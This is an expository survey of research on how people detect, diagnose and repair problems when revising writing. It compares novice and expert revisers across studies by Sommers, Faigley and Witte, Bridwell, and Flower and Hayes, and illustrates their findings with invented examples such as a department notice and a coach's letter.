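# Detecting and Diagnosing Problems in Expert Revision of Writing

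## Levels of problem in a text, and the difference between detecting and diagnosing one

Revision means rereading a text, whether your own or someone else's, to find and change what is wrong or weak. For most of the twentieth century, American writing courses taught it as copy-editing, a last pass for spelling and grammar. In *Revision*, a survey of the early research, Guislain (1988) traces this to the view that the writer already has the truth and need only record it correctly. In the 1970s researchers began to study how people actually revise, and they soon found that experienced writers and beginners look for different things. A draft with perfect spelling can still have a weak argument or the wrong tone for its readers. This matters more now that AI systems write many first drafts in fluent prose.

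Haugaard and Dam-Jensen note that "revision" refers both to the mental process of changing a text and to the changes themselves. Only the changes are visible, so researchers study the process by dividing it into steps. Detection is noticing that something in a text is wrong, whether or not one can say what. Diagnosis is identifying it as a known kind of problem, which suggests its cause and possible remedies. Correction is a change that succeeds in removing the problem.

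The distinction between detecting and diagnosing a problem comes from the psychologist John Hayes, the writing researcher Linda Flower and their colleagues. In their account, which Guislain summarises, a reviser has diagnosed a problem once they can place it in a class of problems they already know. This is a matter of degree, since a reviser's idea of a problem can range from a vague unease to an exact description.

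### Three faults in one notice

Suppose that a university department wants to tell its first-year students how to register for seminars, and a member of staff drafts this:

> Seminar registration closes on Friday at noon. The tutor will speak to the adviser on Thursday, and she will then sign the usual forms. Forms recieved late go to the bottom of the pile. As we all saw last autumn, most first-years leave this to the last day, so let us hold the line on extensions.

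The misspelling "recieved" is a surface problem, which is a fault of spelling, grammar, punctuation or format. The pronoun "she" is a local problem, which is a fault of wording or meaning within a sentence or between neighbouring sentences. It could refer to the tutor or the adviser, so a student cannot tell whose signature to get. The tone is a global problem, which is a fault of argument, structure, purpose or fit to the audience that concerns the whole text. The writer talks about the students as if to colleagues, but the students are the readers.

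These levels overlap in practice. The introduction to Horning and Becker's *Revision* (2006), a guide to the field, accepts the usual split between revising whole texts and editing sentences but finds it limited, because a text becomes coherent only as it moves from one sentence to the next. In the notice, "the usual forms" is a problem with three words, but it is also a sign that the notice is written for the wrong audience, since new students have never seen the forms.

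### Noticing, naming and repairing

Guislain reproduces a table, adapted from Hayes and Flower's group, that pairs each reading skill with the problems it exposes. Readers find spelling faults by decoding words, ambiguities and unclear referents by applying knowledge of meaning, and an unsuitable tone by considering what the audience needs. Someone who reads the notice only word by word will probably catch only the misspelling "recieved".

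Most literate adults detect and diagnose the error in "recieved" almost simultaneously, seeing at once that two letters are switched. But a reader may also notice that the word looks odd and correct it without diagnosing the error, by trying two or three spellings and choosing the one that looks right.

The pronoun shows the difference between detection and diagnosis more clearly. A reviser who has to read the second sentence twice has detected a problem, but diagnosing it means recognizing that "she" has two possible antecedents. The reviser then knows to ask the department who signs and to replace "she" with a noun. Without the diagnosis, the reviser can only reword the sentence. "See your adviser on Thursday for a signature" happens to fix the problem if the adviser is the one who signs. "Once they have spoken on Thursday, she will sign the usual forms" is smoother than the original but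 just as ambiguous.

For the tone, detection might be only a feeling that the last sentence sounds rude. A reviser who stops there may delete the sentence and think the problem is fixed. A reviser who diagnoses the fault, that the writer has addressed staff instead of students, goes back through the rest of the notice and reconsiders "the usual forms" and "the bottom of the pile". But a reviser could also put the draft aside and write a new notice with a nervous eighteen-year-old in mind, which might remove every sign of the wrong audience without the reviser ever diagnosing the fault.

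In their 1986 model, Flower, Hayes and colleagues use "rewrite" for expressing the content afresh without a diagnosis and "revise" for repairing a diagnosed fault. "Revise" is easily confused with revision as a whole, and Hayes replaced it with "repairing" in *What Triggers Revision?* (2004). Becker explains in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* (2006) that rewriting looks simpler but can overload working memory, because the writer has to plan and compose again. Repairing requires less new text but more knowledge, because the reviser has to recognize familiar faults and know the remedies that fit them.

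There is evidence that people can detect problems in a text without being able to diagnose them well. Guislain describes an experiment in which the Canadian psychologists Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had ninety children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades stop after every sentence they wrote. Each child chose one of eleven ready-made evaluations, explained the choice, and then chose one of six tactics for dealing with the problem. The evaluations were mostly appropriate, but only the eighth-graders, on average, gave appropriate reasons for them. Guislain cautions that the younger children may have lacked practice in explaining faults more than the ability to do it.

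### Coding the changes

To compare revisers, researchers need a way to sort the changes each one makes. Some early schemes sorted them by the size of the unit changed (word, phrase, sentence or theme). But size is a poor guide to importance. Replacing "Friday" with "Monday" in the notice changes only one word but moves the deadline, while a reviser could rewrite the whole third sentence without changing its meaning.

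In *Analyzing Revision* (1981), Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte proposed a taxonomy of revisions based on meaning and used it to compare students with expert adults. The version that Guislain reproduces mainly separates surface changes, which "do not bring new information to a text or remove old information", from text-base changes, which add or delete content. Surface changes are either formal or meaning-preserving. Text-base changes affect the macrostructure of the text if a summary of it would have to change, and the microstructure if it would not.

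| Class of change | What it covers | Example from the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Spelling, tense, number, modality, abbreviation, punctuation, format | "recieved" becomes "received" |
| Meaning-preserving | The same content in other words | "speak to" becomes "talk to" |
| Microstructure | New or deleted content that leaves a summary as it was | The reviser adds that the adviser's office is on the second floor |
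| Macrostructure | New or deleted content that would alter a summary | The deadline moves from Friday to Monday |

Every change outside the formal class is also one of six operations: addition, deletion, substitution, permutation (reordering), distribution (spreading one unit's content over several) or consolidation (merging several units into one).

The summary test takes some judgement. A one-sentence summary of the notice might be "Register for seminars by noon on Friday with a signed form, and expect no extensions." It would include a new deadline but not the second floor. A longer summary might include who signs the form, so coders have to agree on roughly how long the summary should be. They may also disagree about the change from "she" to "the adviser". The change preserves meaning if readers could have worked out the referent from the context; otherwise it adds information and belongs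 to the microstructure.

Faigley and Witte's classes describe changes, though they are easily mistaken for levels of problem. Their "surface changes" include paraphrase as well as spelling and punctuation. A reviser can also fix a global problem with small changes. For example, replacing "the usual forms" with "your registration form", and the last sentence with "Please do not leave this to the last day, as we cannot give extensions", makes the notice suit its readers. The one-sentence summary still holds, so a coder would record no macrostructure change. A low count of macrostructure changes is therefore weak evidence that a reviser ignored the audience.

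### How researchers observe the steps

Two versions of a draft are the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers compare them and code each difference. *Re3* (2024), a framework and dataset for studying how documents change in collaborative writing, labels edits by action and by intent. The intent is an inference from the change. If a reviser replaces "she" with "the adviser", the obvious label is clarity, whether the reviser noticed that "she" could refer to two people or merely prefers nouns to pronouns.

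So an edit does not prove that the reviser diagnosed the problem. The introduction to Horning and Becker's book describes students who have learned to hunt for mistakes. When they notice that a word keeps recurring, they swap in a synonym here and there, but the repetition was a symptom of poorly ordered ideas, and they leave the order unchanged. When a passage seems disconnected, they add a "moreover" or a "however". They have detected a problem, but their remedy suggests that they have misjudged what it is. An edit may not even prove detection, because a reviser who retypes the whole notice can remove the ambiguous "she" without seeing that it was ambiguous.

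Keystroke-logging software records every key press and its time, so researchers can recover some of what a pair of drafts leaves out, including the order of the changes and those that the writer made and then undid. *A Product- and Process-Oriented Tagset for Revisions in Writing* shows how to use such logs together with screen replays and eye tracking. Its scheme covers a revision's trigger, the writer's evaluation, the action taken, its place in the text, its timing and its duration, among other properties. Logs record behaviour precisely but give little evidence of the reasons for it. A writer who pauses for ten seconds before "she" could be doubting the pronoun or looking out of the window. Logs also miss the changes that a writer makes mentally before typing, which Guislain, following Witte, counts as revision too.

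To learn why revisers make changes, researchers use the think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what a person says while doing a task. A reviser who mutters "who's *she*?" shows that they have detected a problem, which no draft would record, and one who adds "it could be either of them" has come close to a diagnosis. But people say only part of what they think. They may fix "recieved" so quickly that they never mention it, and a silent correction gives little evidence of whether they could have named the fault. When researchers ask them to explain themselves, they may also give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

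A more direct approach is to ask readers whether they know what is wrong. Becker describes a 1983 study by Bereiter and Scardamalia in which sixth- and twelfth-graders read essays and put a green mark where they knew exactly what the problem was and a red mark where they were unsure. They then picked from thirteen cards with diagnoses such as "Incomplete idea". The red marks record problems that a reader senses but cannot name, which tend to be missing from edits and logs.

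None of these methods establishes how many problems there were to find. Researchers can control that number by planting problems in a text and recording who reports them. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, tried this with twenty sixth-graders and ended up with doubts about the method. Each child read four ten-sentence paragraphs in which the eighth sentence did not belong. In a description of a circus, for instance, that sentence was about the mother's best dish falling off the dinner table. The researchers then asked questions ranging from "Any comments?" to "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" Only 56 percent of the nine better readers and 18 percent of the eleven weaker ones mentioned all four errors.

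The materials caused part of the trouble. In one story, a teacher was meant to seem out of place, but some children decided that the teacher must be at Sunday school, so the sentence made sense to them. Without that story, the figures rise to 88 and 45 percent. The questions also affected the results. Children left 22 errors unmentioned after the early questions, then mentioned five of them when asked directly about sentences that didn't fit.

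Winograd and Johnston list twelve reasons why readers might not mention an error, apart from poor monitoring of their own understanding. Readers may assume the writer slipped and pass over it, or expect a later sentence to clear it up. They may make an inference that resolves it, or hesitate to criticise the person running the test. They may also be reading for the main idea, and be right that they have understood it. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* reports that readers looked back more often at sentences that conflicted with the rest of a passage. Looking back is some evidence that a reader noticed a problem, even if the reader doesn't mention it.

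The absence of an edit is equally hard to interpret. Hayes and Flower's group recognized that a reviser may detect a problem and decide to ignore it or fix it later. A secretary may see that the notice is too brusque but leave it alone because the head of department wrote it. Another secretary, who knows that the tutor is a man, will leave "she" unchanged because it doesn't seem ambiguous.

### The measures

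Studies of revision repeatedly use four measures. For example, a reviser might mark "recieved" as a misspelling, say that the last sentence "sounds off" but not know why, and object to "on Friday at noon", which is good English. The reviser might also miss the third fault, "she". They might then rewrite the notice from scratch for students and remove all three faults.

| Measure | How to calculate it | This reviser |
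|---|---|---|
| Share of problems detected | Problems detected ÷ problems present | 2 of 3 |
| Share of detected problems diagnosed | Problems diagnosed ÷ problems detected | 1 of 2 |
| Share gone from the final text | Problems absent at the end ÷ problems present at the start | 3 of 3 |
| False alarms | Number of sound passages marked as faulty | 1 |

The detection and removal figures can differ widely in real studies too. Becker reports that expert writers in the 1986 study by Flower, Hayes and colleagues detected 58 percent of the planted problems, but 91 percent were gone when they finished.

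Each figure can mislead on its own. A reader who marks every line as faulty will detect every problem, and only the number of false alarms will reveal this. The diagnosis figure covers only the problems a reader detected, so someone who finds nothing but spelling errors and names them all scores 100 percent. The share of problems gone from the final text leaves out any new ones the reviser introduced. When researchers use a draft without planted problems, they must first get judges to agree on what is wrong with it, which is harder for tone or argument than for spelling.

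## Students and experienced writers revising essays

Researchers were comparing students with experienced writers before anyone tested detection by planting problems in texts. They collected drafts, counted the changes and sometimes asked the writers to explain them. Many expected good writers to simply revise more. Donald Murray, a professional writer and writing teacher, held that rewriting separates the professional from the amateur. Guislain describes an early study by Charles Stallard (1974) that seemed to support him. Stallard compared fifteen good student writers with fifteen students chosen at random. The good writers made about twelve changes per paper and the others about four. But only six of the 248 changes were at the paragraph level, so even the good writers left the larger structure of their essays almost unchanged.

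### Rewording and looking for the argument

*Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared twenty students with twenty experienced writers. The students were freshmen at Boston University and the University of Oklahoma in their first semester of composition, and had scored 450 to 600 on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The experienced writers were journalists, editors and academics from Boston and Oklahoma City.

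Each person wrote three essays (one expressive, one explanatory and one persuasive) and rewrote each twice, which gave Sommers nine texts per writer and 360 in all. She coded the changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme). A "theme" was the extended statement of one idea. She also interviewed the writers about their revisions and used the transcripts to draw up a "scale of concerns" for each one. The scale recorded what the writer cared about first, second and third, and whether that order changed from draft to draft.

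In Sommers's study, the students mainly substituted or deleted words and rarely added or reordered anything. The experienced writers used all four operations at all four levels. Most of their changes were to sentences, and most were additions or deletions. Sommers gives no figures for these frequencies, so readers cannot tell how wide the gap between the groups was or how much the twenty people in each group differed from one another.

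In the interviews, most of the students avoided the word "revision", which they thought of as a teacher's word, and talked about "marking out" or "redoing" instead. They mostly described replacing one word with another. One student used a thesaurus whenever a word seemed bland or trite. In Sommers's view, the students assumed that they already knew what they wanted to say and needed only better words for it. If an essay had come easily, they saw no reason to revise it. They stopped revising once they were satisfied that they had broken no rules, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. They changed their ideas only when they tried out two or three opening paragraphs.

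The students worried a good deal about repetition, but they noticed repeated words and missed repeated ideas, much like the students in Horning and Becker's book who swap in synonyms. If the first and third paragraphs of an essay both argue that exercise is important for health, the third still repeats the first after its "important" is changed to "vital".

The experienced writers said their first aim was to find the shape of their argument, which they called a "framework", a "pattern" or a "design". They expected a first draft to be scattered, because they wrote it to find out what they wanted to say. Their second concern was the reader. One of them, writing about the energy crisis, replaced public examples with private ones, thinking these would be less controversial and so more persuasive. Sommers argues that imagining a reader lets writers look at a draft from outside and notice where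 it fails to do what they intended.

These writers also put off some of the work on purpose. One compared herself to Con Edison, New York's electricity company, which cut off some areas during the 1977 power failure to keep its generators running. In her first two drafts she held back her urge to edit, and in the third she held back new ideas so that she would finish. The writers thought about argument and style in every draft, though in different proportions, so Sommers warns against reading this as a strict sequence.

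The experienced writers talked a lot about argument but made most of their changes to sentences. These findings are compatible, because a writer usually changes an argument by adding and cutting sentences, and Sommers's levels record only the size of a change. The evidence that experienced writers attend to argument therefore comes more from what they said than from the coding.

Writers can be wrong about how they revise. Murray believed that he and other writers revised first for themselves, to discover what they had to say, and only then for an audience. Carol Berkenkotter studied him at work and, as Guislain recounts, found that he made his most substantial changes when he thought about his readers. This supports Sommers on the importance of readers, but it is also a reason to be careful with interviews.

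### Sensing that something is wrong

Sommers asked the students why they had not made more changes. In her summary, they "knew something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. On this account, the students had detected a global problem but could not diagnose it. They had methods for changing words and phrases, but none for reordering a line of reasoning or asking what the essay was for.

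Later in the same article, Sommers writes that students "do not see the incongruities" between what they intended and what they wrote. This is hard to reconcile with their answers. Perhaps they sensed a problem with the essay as a whole but couldn't find where it went wrong. The answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Sommers condensed many replies into one. Her question also implied that there was more to do, so some students may have claimed a suspicion they never had while revising.

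She blames teaching more than unwillingness, and a 1979 survey by Susan Wall and Anthony Petrosky, which Guislain summarises, offers some support. They questioned 248 freshmen in 22 composition classes, and about 70 percent said they had seldom or never had to revise beyond correcting errors. The students were relying on memory, but if they were right, many had had little or no practice in the kind of revision that Sommers's experienced writers described.

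In *Intentions and Revisions*, Sommers follows two writers through the same assignment, a magazine article on the biggest mistakes that parents make. Rita, a second-semester freshman, settled within minutes on the thesis that domineering parents leave their children dependent on others and without a character of their own. She then spent forty minutes, a third of her composing time, on five versions of the introduction. She crossed out the first four, saying "No, this isn't what I want to say at all." She could tell that these versions were wrong, but she kept trying new sentences without working out why.

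In her second draft, Rita added other kinds of parents to the introduction, including carefree and athletic ones. Her composition teacher had criticised her for writing short introductions and giving too few examples, and she had turned this into a rule that more is better. Ten independent evaluators judged the second draft worse than the first, because the new examples led away from her point about domineering parents. The teacher may well have been right about Rita's earlier essays, but Rita mistakenly applied the same diagnosis to an essay with a different problem.

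Walter, a published writer who also taught writing, started with an anecdote about a much-admired couple whose four children had ended up with wrecked lives, without yet knowing what the story showed. Halfway through the draft, he worked out that his point was that many parents let ideas about raising children replace a relationship with them. After finishing the draft, he went back to the opening. He cut the children's cello, viola and piano, which had made the family seem quaint, and added the parents' political causes and their talk about famous psychologists.

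Walter's mention of the cello became a problem only once he knew what the anecdote was for. A reader of his first draft could not have objected that it was irrelevant, because the anecdote did not yet have the purpose that made it so. Rita settled on her thesis before she started, so she was less likely to discover a problem of this kind.

### Do better writers revise more?

Faigley and Witte (1981) compared the revisions of six inexperienced student writers, six advanced students and six expert writers, all professionals, using their own taxonomy to code the changes. The experts made 144 changes per 1,000 words, fewer than the advanced students, but a larger share of the experts' changes affected the content.

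| Group | Share of changes that affected content | Content changes per 1,000 words during the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced students | 12% | 3 |
| Advanced students | 24% | 10.4 |
| Expert adults | 34% | 15.4 |

The shares alone could mislead, since a writer who makes few surface changes will have a high share of content changes even without making many. The figures for the first draft avoid this problem, and they show that the experts were already changing content while they drafted, which the inexperienced students rarely did. With six people in a group, though, one unusual writer can change the average a lot, and the experts did not all revise in the same way.

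In a second study, Faigley and Witte asked the expert adults to revise first drafts by three of the inexperienced students as if the drafts were their own. In their own second drafts, the students had made 98 surface changes per 1,000 words but only 1.3 macrostructure changes, the kind that would alter a summary of the text. The experts had revised their own writing relatively lightly, but they made far more macrostructure changes than the students did to these drafts, which seemed to need them.

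Lillian Bridwell's 1980 study was larger and included ratings of quality. She had twelfth-graders at a Georgia high school describe a place they knew well, and analysed a random sample of 100 papers. The students received a fact sheet the day before they started writing so they could collect ideas. They wrote in blue ink on the first day and revised in black on the second, so Bridwell could tell when they had made each change. She sorted the changes into seven levels, from surface features such as spelling to the whole text, and independent raters scored both drafts.

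The students made an average of 61 changes each, 57 percent of them at the surface or word level. Their second drafts were longer than the first and received higher scores. But the amount of revision was a poor guide to a paper's quality. Guislain reports that one of the least revised papers received high ratings, while the most heavily revised ones ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

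Some of the poorer writers in Bridwell's study changed very little. Others made many changes while drafting, but only to words and surface features. The more successful students spread their changes across the levels of revision and across both days. A high number of changes can come from a strong writer rethinking an essay or a weak one fussing over every line, and a low number can come from a strong first draft or a student who has given up.

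### What the counts leave out

Writers can notice a problem and leave it alone, so a low count of changes does not prove poor detection. Sharon Pianko (1979) observed seventeen college writers, none of whom attempted a major revision. She attributed this to their lack of commitment to school writing, which they wanted to finish as quickly as possible. Bridwell's students may have lacked commitment too, since they knew that nobody would grade their essays, although the researchers offered a chance of publication. Bridwell wrote that the students varied in their "perception of the need to revise or willingness to revise", and only perception is a matter of detection.

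Witte argued in 1985 that writers may have little left to revise if they solve problems while planning, before they write anything down. In the notice about seminar registration, for example, a secretary who pictures a nervous first-year before typing will never write "the usual forms". A colleague who writes the phrase and then replaces it has made one more revision, but has shown no more awareness of the audience.

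Planning may explain why Faigley and Witte's experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, and why a highly rated paper in Bridwell's study had few changes. But the drafts alone don't show whether it does, because the experts might also have found the task easy or thought a quick draft good enough. Faigley and Witte stressed that revision depends on the situation as well as on skill. The writer's purpose, the genre, the length of the text, and the writer's familiarity with the subject and audience can all affect how much there is to change.

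Sommers did not have anyone rate the 360 essays. Guislain thinks it was probably safe to assume that the experienced writers produced better ones, but their first drafts may have been better too, in which case the difference would be weak evidence about revision. Bridwell had ratings for both drafts and could show that the second was usually better, but not which changes had improved it. Her students also had a night to think between the two sessions. Rita's second draft shows that a reviser can add a good deal of content and make an essay worse.

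Writers who revise their own drafts are also hard to compare because they are not all facing the same problems. Sommers asked all forty writers to suggest revisions to one composition by an anonymous author, but she reports no separate results for that task. In Faigley and Witte's second study, students revised their own essays, and experts revised the same drafts without knowing the students. Unlike the students, the experts had no attachment to the existing sentences and could not know what the writer had meant to say. Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997), in *La révision de texte*, later removed that difference by giving 35 secondary-school students and eight teachers of French the same four stories, which contained problems at three levels of text structure.

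## Rewriting a coach's letter: the 1986 study of detection and diagnosis

Eleven years before Vigneau and colleagues, Linda Flower, John Hayes, Linda Carey, Karen Schriver and James Stratman also gave every reviser the same text. It was a letter from a college coach to a colleague about taking part in college sports, and students, teachers and professional writers had to turn it into a handout for freshmen. The researchers planted problems in the letter and had the revisers think aloud as they worked. *Detection, Diagnosis, and the Strategies of Revision* (1986) reports the study, and *Cognitive Processes in Revision* (1987) sets out the full model.

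The change of reader also creates global problems. For example, one coach might write to another that "the new ones always vanish after a week of early practice". A colleague would find this useful, but a freshman would find it insulting and still wouldn't know when practice starts. The reviser has to see that the reader, the purpose and the format have all changed. Correcting the letter sentence by sentence won't help, since every sentence may already be correct.

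According to Becker, the students had more trouble than the expert writers detecting the planted problems, and they added many new ones as they rewrote. She gives percentages only for the experts. Neither she nor Guislain reports how many people took part, what kinds of problem the researchers planted, or what share of the detected problems each group diagnosed. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how experts and novices work than of how large the gap between them is.

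### The reviser's idea of the task

In 1981 Flower and Hayes published a model of writing with three processes: planning, translating (putting ideas into sentences) and reviewing. Reviewing consisted only of evaluating and changing the text. Other models, such as Bereiter and Scardamalia's compare-diagnose-operate procedure, started from a mismatch between the text and what its writer had meant. This starting point doesn't suit the coach's letter very well, because the revisers had not written it and had no earlier intention to compare it with.

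The 1987 definition of revision is broader. As Guislain reports it, revision is "the writer's attempt to improve a plan or text", and revisers can judge by several standards. They can compare the letter with general criteria for good prose or with what the coach seems to have meant. They can also judge their own plan for the handout before writing any of it. Hayes and colleagues thought that judging plans might contribute most to high-quality revision, and that experts' real advantage was the attention they gave it. As Witte had pointed out, little of this work is visible in a finished draft.

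The process begins with task definition, the reviser's own idea of what revising requires. Most people never put this idea into words, but it determines which faults they look for, in what order, and how they divide their attention. Someone who sets out to clean up the English in the coach's letter will find different problems from someone who wants the letter to get a nervous freshman to a tryout.

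Hayes and colleagues found that experts knew more about planning a revision and knew of more possible problems to look for. Experts also considered the situation and the purpose of the text when they set goals. Novices did not plan their approach to the whole task, and they based their goals more on general rules about writing than on the text itself. The researchers wrote that students see revision "largely as a sentence-level task", while experts see it as a whole-text task.

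A reviser can also work hard towards the wrong goal. Guislain mentions two students from case studies that Thomas Newkirk published in 1981. One left out important detail for fear of boring the audience. The other resisted changes that the writing needed, believing that there is only one way to express an idea. Both students had standards, but these drew their attention away from the problems in their writing.

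Hayes and colleagues treated the task definition as something that new information can change at any point. Suppose a reviser is halfway through the handout when the coach mentions that most of the readers have never played on a team. The word "tryout" now needs an explanation, and the reviser may have to go back over paragraphs they had already approved.

### What each kind of reading reveals

Once revisers have some idea of the task, they read the text to understand and judge it. The first two columns below contain the full table of reading skills and problems from Hayes and colleagues, as Guislain reproduces it. The third column adds invented examples from a coach's letter that someone is turning into a handout.

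| Reading skill | Problem it reveals | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding words | Spelling faults | "atheletes" |
| Applying knowledge of grammar | Grammar faults | "The captains of the team is available on Monday" |
| Applying knowledge of meaning | Ambiguities and unclear referents | "After the trainer spoke to the captain, she left the team" |
| Making factual inferences and filling in specifics | Faulty logic and inconsistencies | Practice is "every weekday", but players have Wednesdays off |
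| Using knowledge of the world | Errors of fact | A basketball team has eleven players on the court |
| Applying the conventions of the genre | Faulty text structure | The handout opens with "Dear Bill" |
| Inferring the gist | Incoherence | A paragraph about tryouts drifts into the price of uniforms |
| Inferring the writer's intentions and point of view | Disorganisation | The news that beginners are welcome comes after a page about injuries |
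| Considering what the audience needs | Unsuitable tone or complexity | "You know what freshmen are like" |

The faults in the last three rows are hard to see because no single sentence contains them. To notice that the price of uniforms doesn't belong, a reader must have an idea of what the paragraph is about, not just check that each sentence is grammatical. Similarly, the page about injuries comes too early only if the handout is meant to encourage people to join. In a safety leaflet, it could be in the right place.

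The remark about freshmen is a fault only because of who will read it. Revisers who never picture those readers can read the remark several times and see nothing wrong, even if they would have winced at it in a handout addressed to themselves.

Hayes and colleagues found that novices were less likely than experts to infer the gist, infer the writer's intentions or consider the reader's needs. A reviser must detect a problem before diagnosing it or choosing a remedy, and novices, in the researchers' words, "give themselves far fewer problems to deal with from the start". A student who finishes quickly and is happy with the result may have dealt with every problem they saw but missed others.

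Novices plausibly read this way for one of two reasons. They may have trouble with the reading itself. Guislain suggests that decoding words and applying grammar may be more automatic for them than working out intentions, so they notice misspellings without trying but need effort to notice poor structure. Or they may be able to read for gist and audience but not think of it as part of revising. Wallace and Hayes provide some support for this second explanation in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, where freshmen revised better after only eight minutes of instruction in revising globally.

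The students were presumably closer in age and experience to the intended readers of the coach's letter than the teachers and professional writers were, yet they had more difficulty revising it. This is a small clue that knowing what it is like to be a freshman doesn't help revisers who don't consider how a freshman would read the text.

### From a vague doubt to a decision

A reviser who detects a problem forms some idea of it, which Hayes and colleagues call a problem representation. At its vaguest, this is a sense that a paragraph "doesn't work". The reviser may get as far as "a beginner would be lost here", which says who is in trouble but not why. "It uses the word 'redshirt' three times before explaining it" is a diagnosis, and the remedy is now fairly obvious. (A redshirt is a college athlete who sits out a season of competition to keep a year of eligibility.)

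The reviser can then ignore the problem, put it off, search for more information, rewrite the passage, or revise it, which here means repairing a diagnosed fault. The first three choices don't immediately change the text. For example, an expert might ignore a clumsy phrase in a paragraph they expect to cut, put off the title until the handout has taken shape, and call the coach to ask whether beginners can really try out.

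Experts and novices both ignored problems, but apparently for different reasons. Experts sometimes did so deliberately. For novices, ignoring a problem was often what Hayes and colleagues call a "default strategy", used when they had no better idea.

Revisers can rewrite a text by redrafting it, starting again from what it is supposed to achieve, or by paraphrasing it, putting the existing content in other words. The difference matters for global problems. Someone who paraphrases "You know what freshmen are like" as "Freshmen, as you are aware, can be unreliable" has not fixed the problem, because the sentence still addresses another coach. A redraft addressed to freshmen would probably omit it.

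Revisers fix a diagnosed problem by using a means-ends table, the model's term for a remembered set of problem types and ways to fix each one. One entry might pair an unclear pronoun with replacing it by a noun, and another an unexplained term with defining it at first use. Experts have more entries. Novices tend to use a few fixed procedures for most of the problems they detect, which helps explain how someone can know a passage is bad and still be unable to improve it.

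### More problems gone than found

The experts removed more of the planted problems than they detected, so they were not simply finding faults and then fixing them. They detected 58 of every 100 problems, but 91 of every 100 were absent from their handouts. At least 33 must therefore have disappeared undetected. The number could be as high as 42, if the experts had noticed all 9 of the surviving problems and left them alone.

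| Of every 100 planted problems | Gone at the end | Still there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 49 to 58 | 0 to 9 | 58 |
| Not detected | 33 to 42 | 0 to 9 | 42 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The two percentages alone imply that between 84 and 100 percent of the detected problems disappeared, as did between 79 and 100 percent of the undetected ones. Because these ranges overlap, for these writers and this letter, detecting a problem may have made no difference to whether it disappeared.

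Flower and colleagues explained this with two rules, which Becker describes. Under the precedence rule, a reviser who discovers a global problem gives it priority and stops searching for others. An expert who sees in the opening lines that the letter addresses the wrong reader already has a reason to replace most of its sentences, so proofreading them first would waste time.

Under the density rule, a reviser who keeps finding problems decides that rewriting everything is more efficient, even if no single problem is serious. Someone who has corrected four mistakes in the first three lines may reasonably expect thirty more and conclude that starting over would be quicker.

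Both rules lead the reviser to write new sentences. A planted problem can appear in the new text only if the reviser carries it over or happens to make the same mistake.

The figures fit either rule because the coach's letter had the wrong audience as well as the planted problems. Choosing between the rules would take an experiment with at least two texts, such as a letter with clean sentences but the wrong audience, and a handout for the right audience with a mistake in every line. If precedence is what matters, revisers should soon stop reporting small faults in the letter. If density matters more, they should give up on the handout.

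Skilled revisers do not always deal with global problems first. Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990), in *Revising Strategies for Different Text Types*, examined how 48 adults and 48 ten-year-olds corrected a short narrative or descriptive text about dolphins. Each text had eight statements and six planted errors. Three errors were within statements, such as words in the wrong place, and three affected the order or choice of statements. A simplified word processor recorded every piece of text the revisers moved.

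The researchers compared each person's sequence of moves with three ideal strategies: correcting everything in one pass, correcting the local errors and then the global ones, or starting with the global ones. They analysed only the 52 people whose final texts were close to the intended version, and 24 of them followed none of the three strategies. Only two adults started with the global errors. On the narrative, seven of the ten better-educated adults in the analysis corrected local and global errors as they came to them.

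This counts against any general habit of putting global problems first, but it is only a weak test of the precedence rule, which makes most sense when fixing the global problem would make the smaller ones irrelevant. The revisers of the dolphin texts could only move, add or remove pieces that the program supplied, and could not write new sentences. Finding two statements in the wrong order therefore gave them no reason to stop looking for a misplaced word.

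### Noticing without saying so

The experts may also have noticed the missing 33 problems without mentioning them, since people who think aloud say only part of what they think. Flower and colleagues described expert revision as "a rapid interplay of conscious and automatic processes". If the experts did notice more than they said, 58 percent is the share of problems that left some trace in the evidence, and the true detection rate was higher.

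The handouts could help settle the matter. If an expert kept one of the coach's sentences and changed only the faulty word, they almost certainly saw the fault, whether or not they mentioned it. If they replaced the whole sentence, they could have removed the fault without noticing it. The same handout could easily contain deliberate but unmentioned corrections in the passages the expert kept and accidental ones in the passages they replaced.

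Silent detection would also affect the comparison between experts and students. If experts correct more faults automatically than students do, the protocols underestimate the experts' detection more, and the real gap is wider than the measured one. But a problem can also disappear for the other reason, so adding the 33 back in would not correct the figure.

Other revisers have shown the opposite pattern. *Factors Relating to EFL Writers' Discourse Level Revision Skills* (Kobayashi and Rinnert, 2001), a study of Japanese students revising in English, mentions a 1982 experiment by Bartlett in which both skilled and less skilled writers detected more problems, such as ambiguous references, than they corrected. The type of task may account for much of the difference. A writer who keeps the sentence around an ambiguous "she" has to work out how to fix it, while someone writing a new handout can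 remove the ambiguity by accident.

A high rate of removal is therefore poor evidence of careful reading. It may instead reflect the reviser's ability to write a good new text, a different and sometimes more useful skill.

### When to rewrite and when to repair

According to Becker, novices tend to choose rewriting over repairing because they expect it to be easier and underestimate how much they will have to hold in memory. This choice led some students to add new problems to the coach's letter.

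The experts also rewrote, apparently a good deal, and with much better results, so rewriting is hardly a beginner's mistake in itself. How well it works depends on how well the reviser understands what the new text has to do. A student who redrafts the handout without deciding what freshmen need to know is roughly like someone writing a first draft without a plan, except that the student also has the coach's phrases in mind.

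Rewriting makes most sense when the text is short, has faults throughout or was meant for a different reader. At least the last of these was true of the coach's letter. Repairing makes more sense when most of the text is sound or its exact wording matters. For example, if the letter quotes the college's eligibility rules, a reviser who puts them in plainer English may accidentally change a condition. Repairing also suits a long report, because rewriting it could take weeks and introduce mistakes into chapters that had none.

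A reviser who has diagnosed a problem, rather than only rewriting the text, can also tell the coach what to avoid next time. An improved text without that explanation is often fine in an office, but much less so in a writing class or an editor's letter to an author.

Diagnosing a problem takes effort, but it takes less with experience. Flower and colleagues illustrate this with chess, citing research in which masters planned no further ahead than normal players but "simply made better plans". A master recognises the arrangement of pieces as a familiar type and knows which moves tend to work in it, while a weaker player may think just as hard about moves that are not worth considering.

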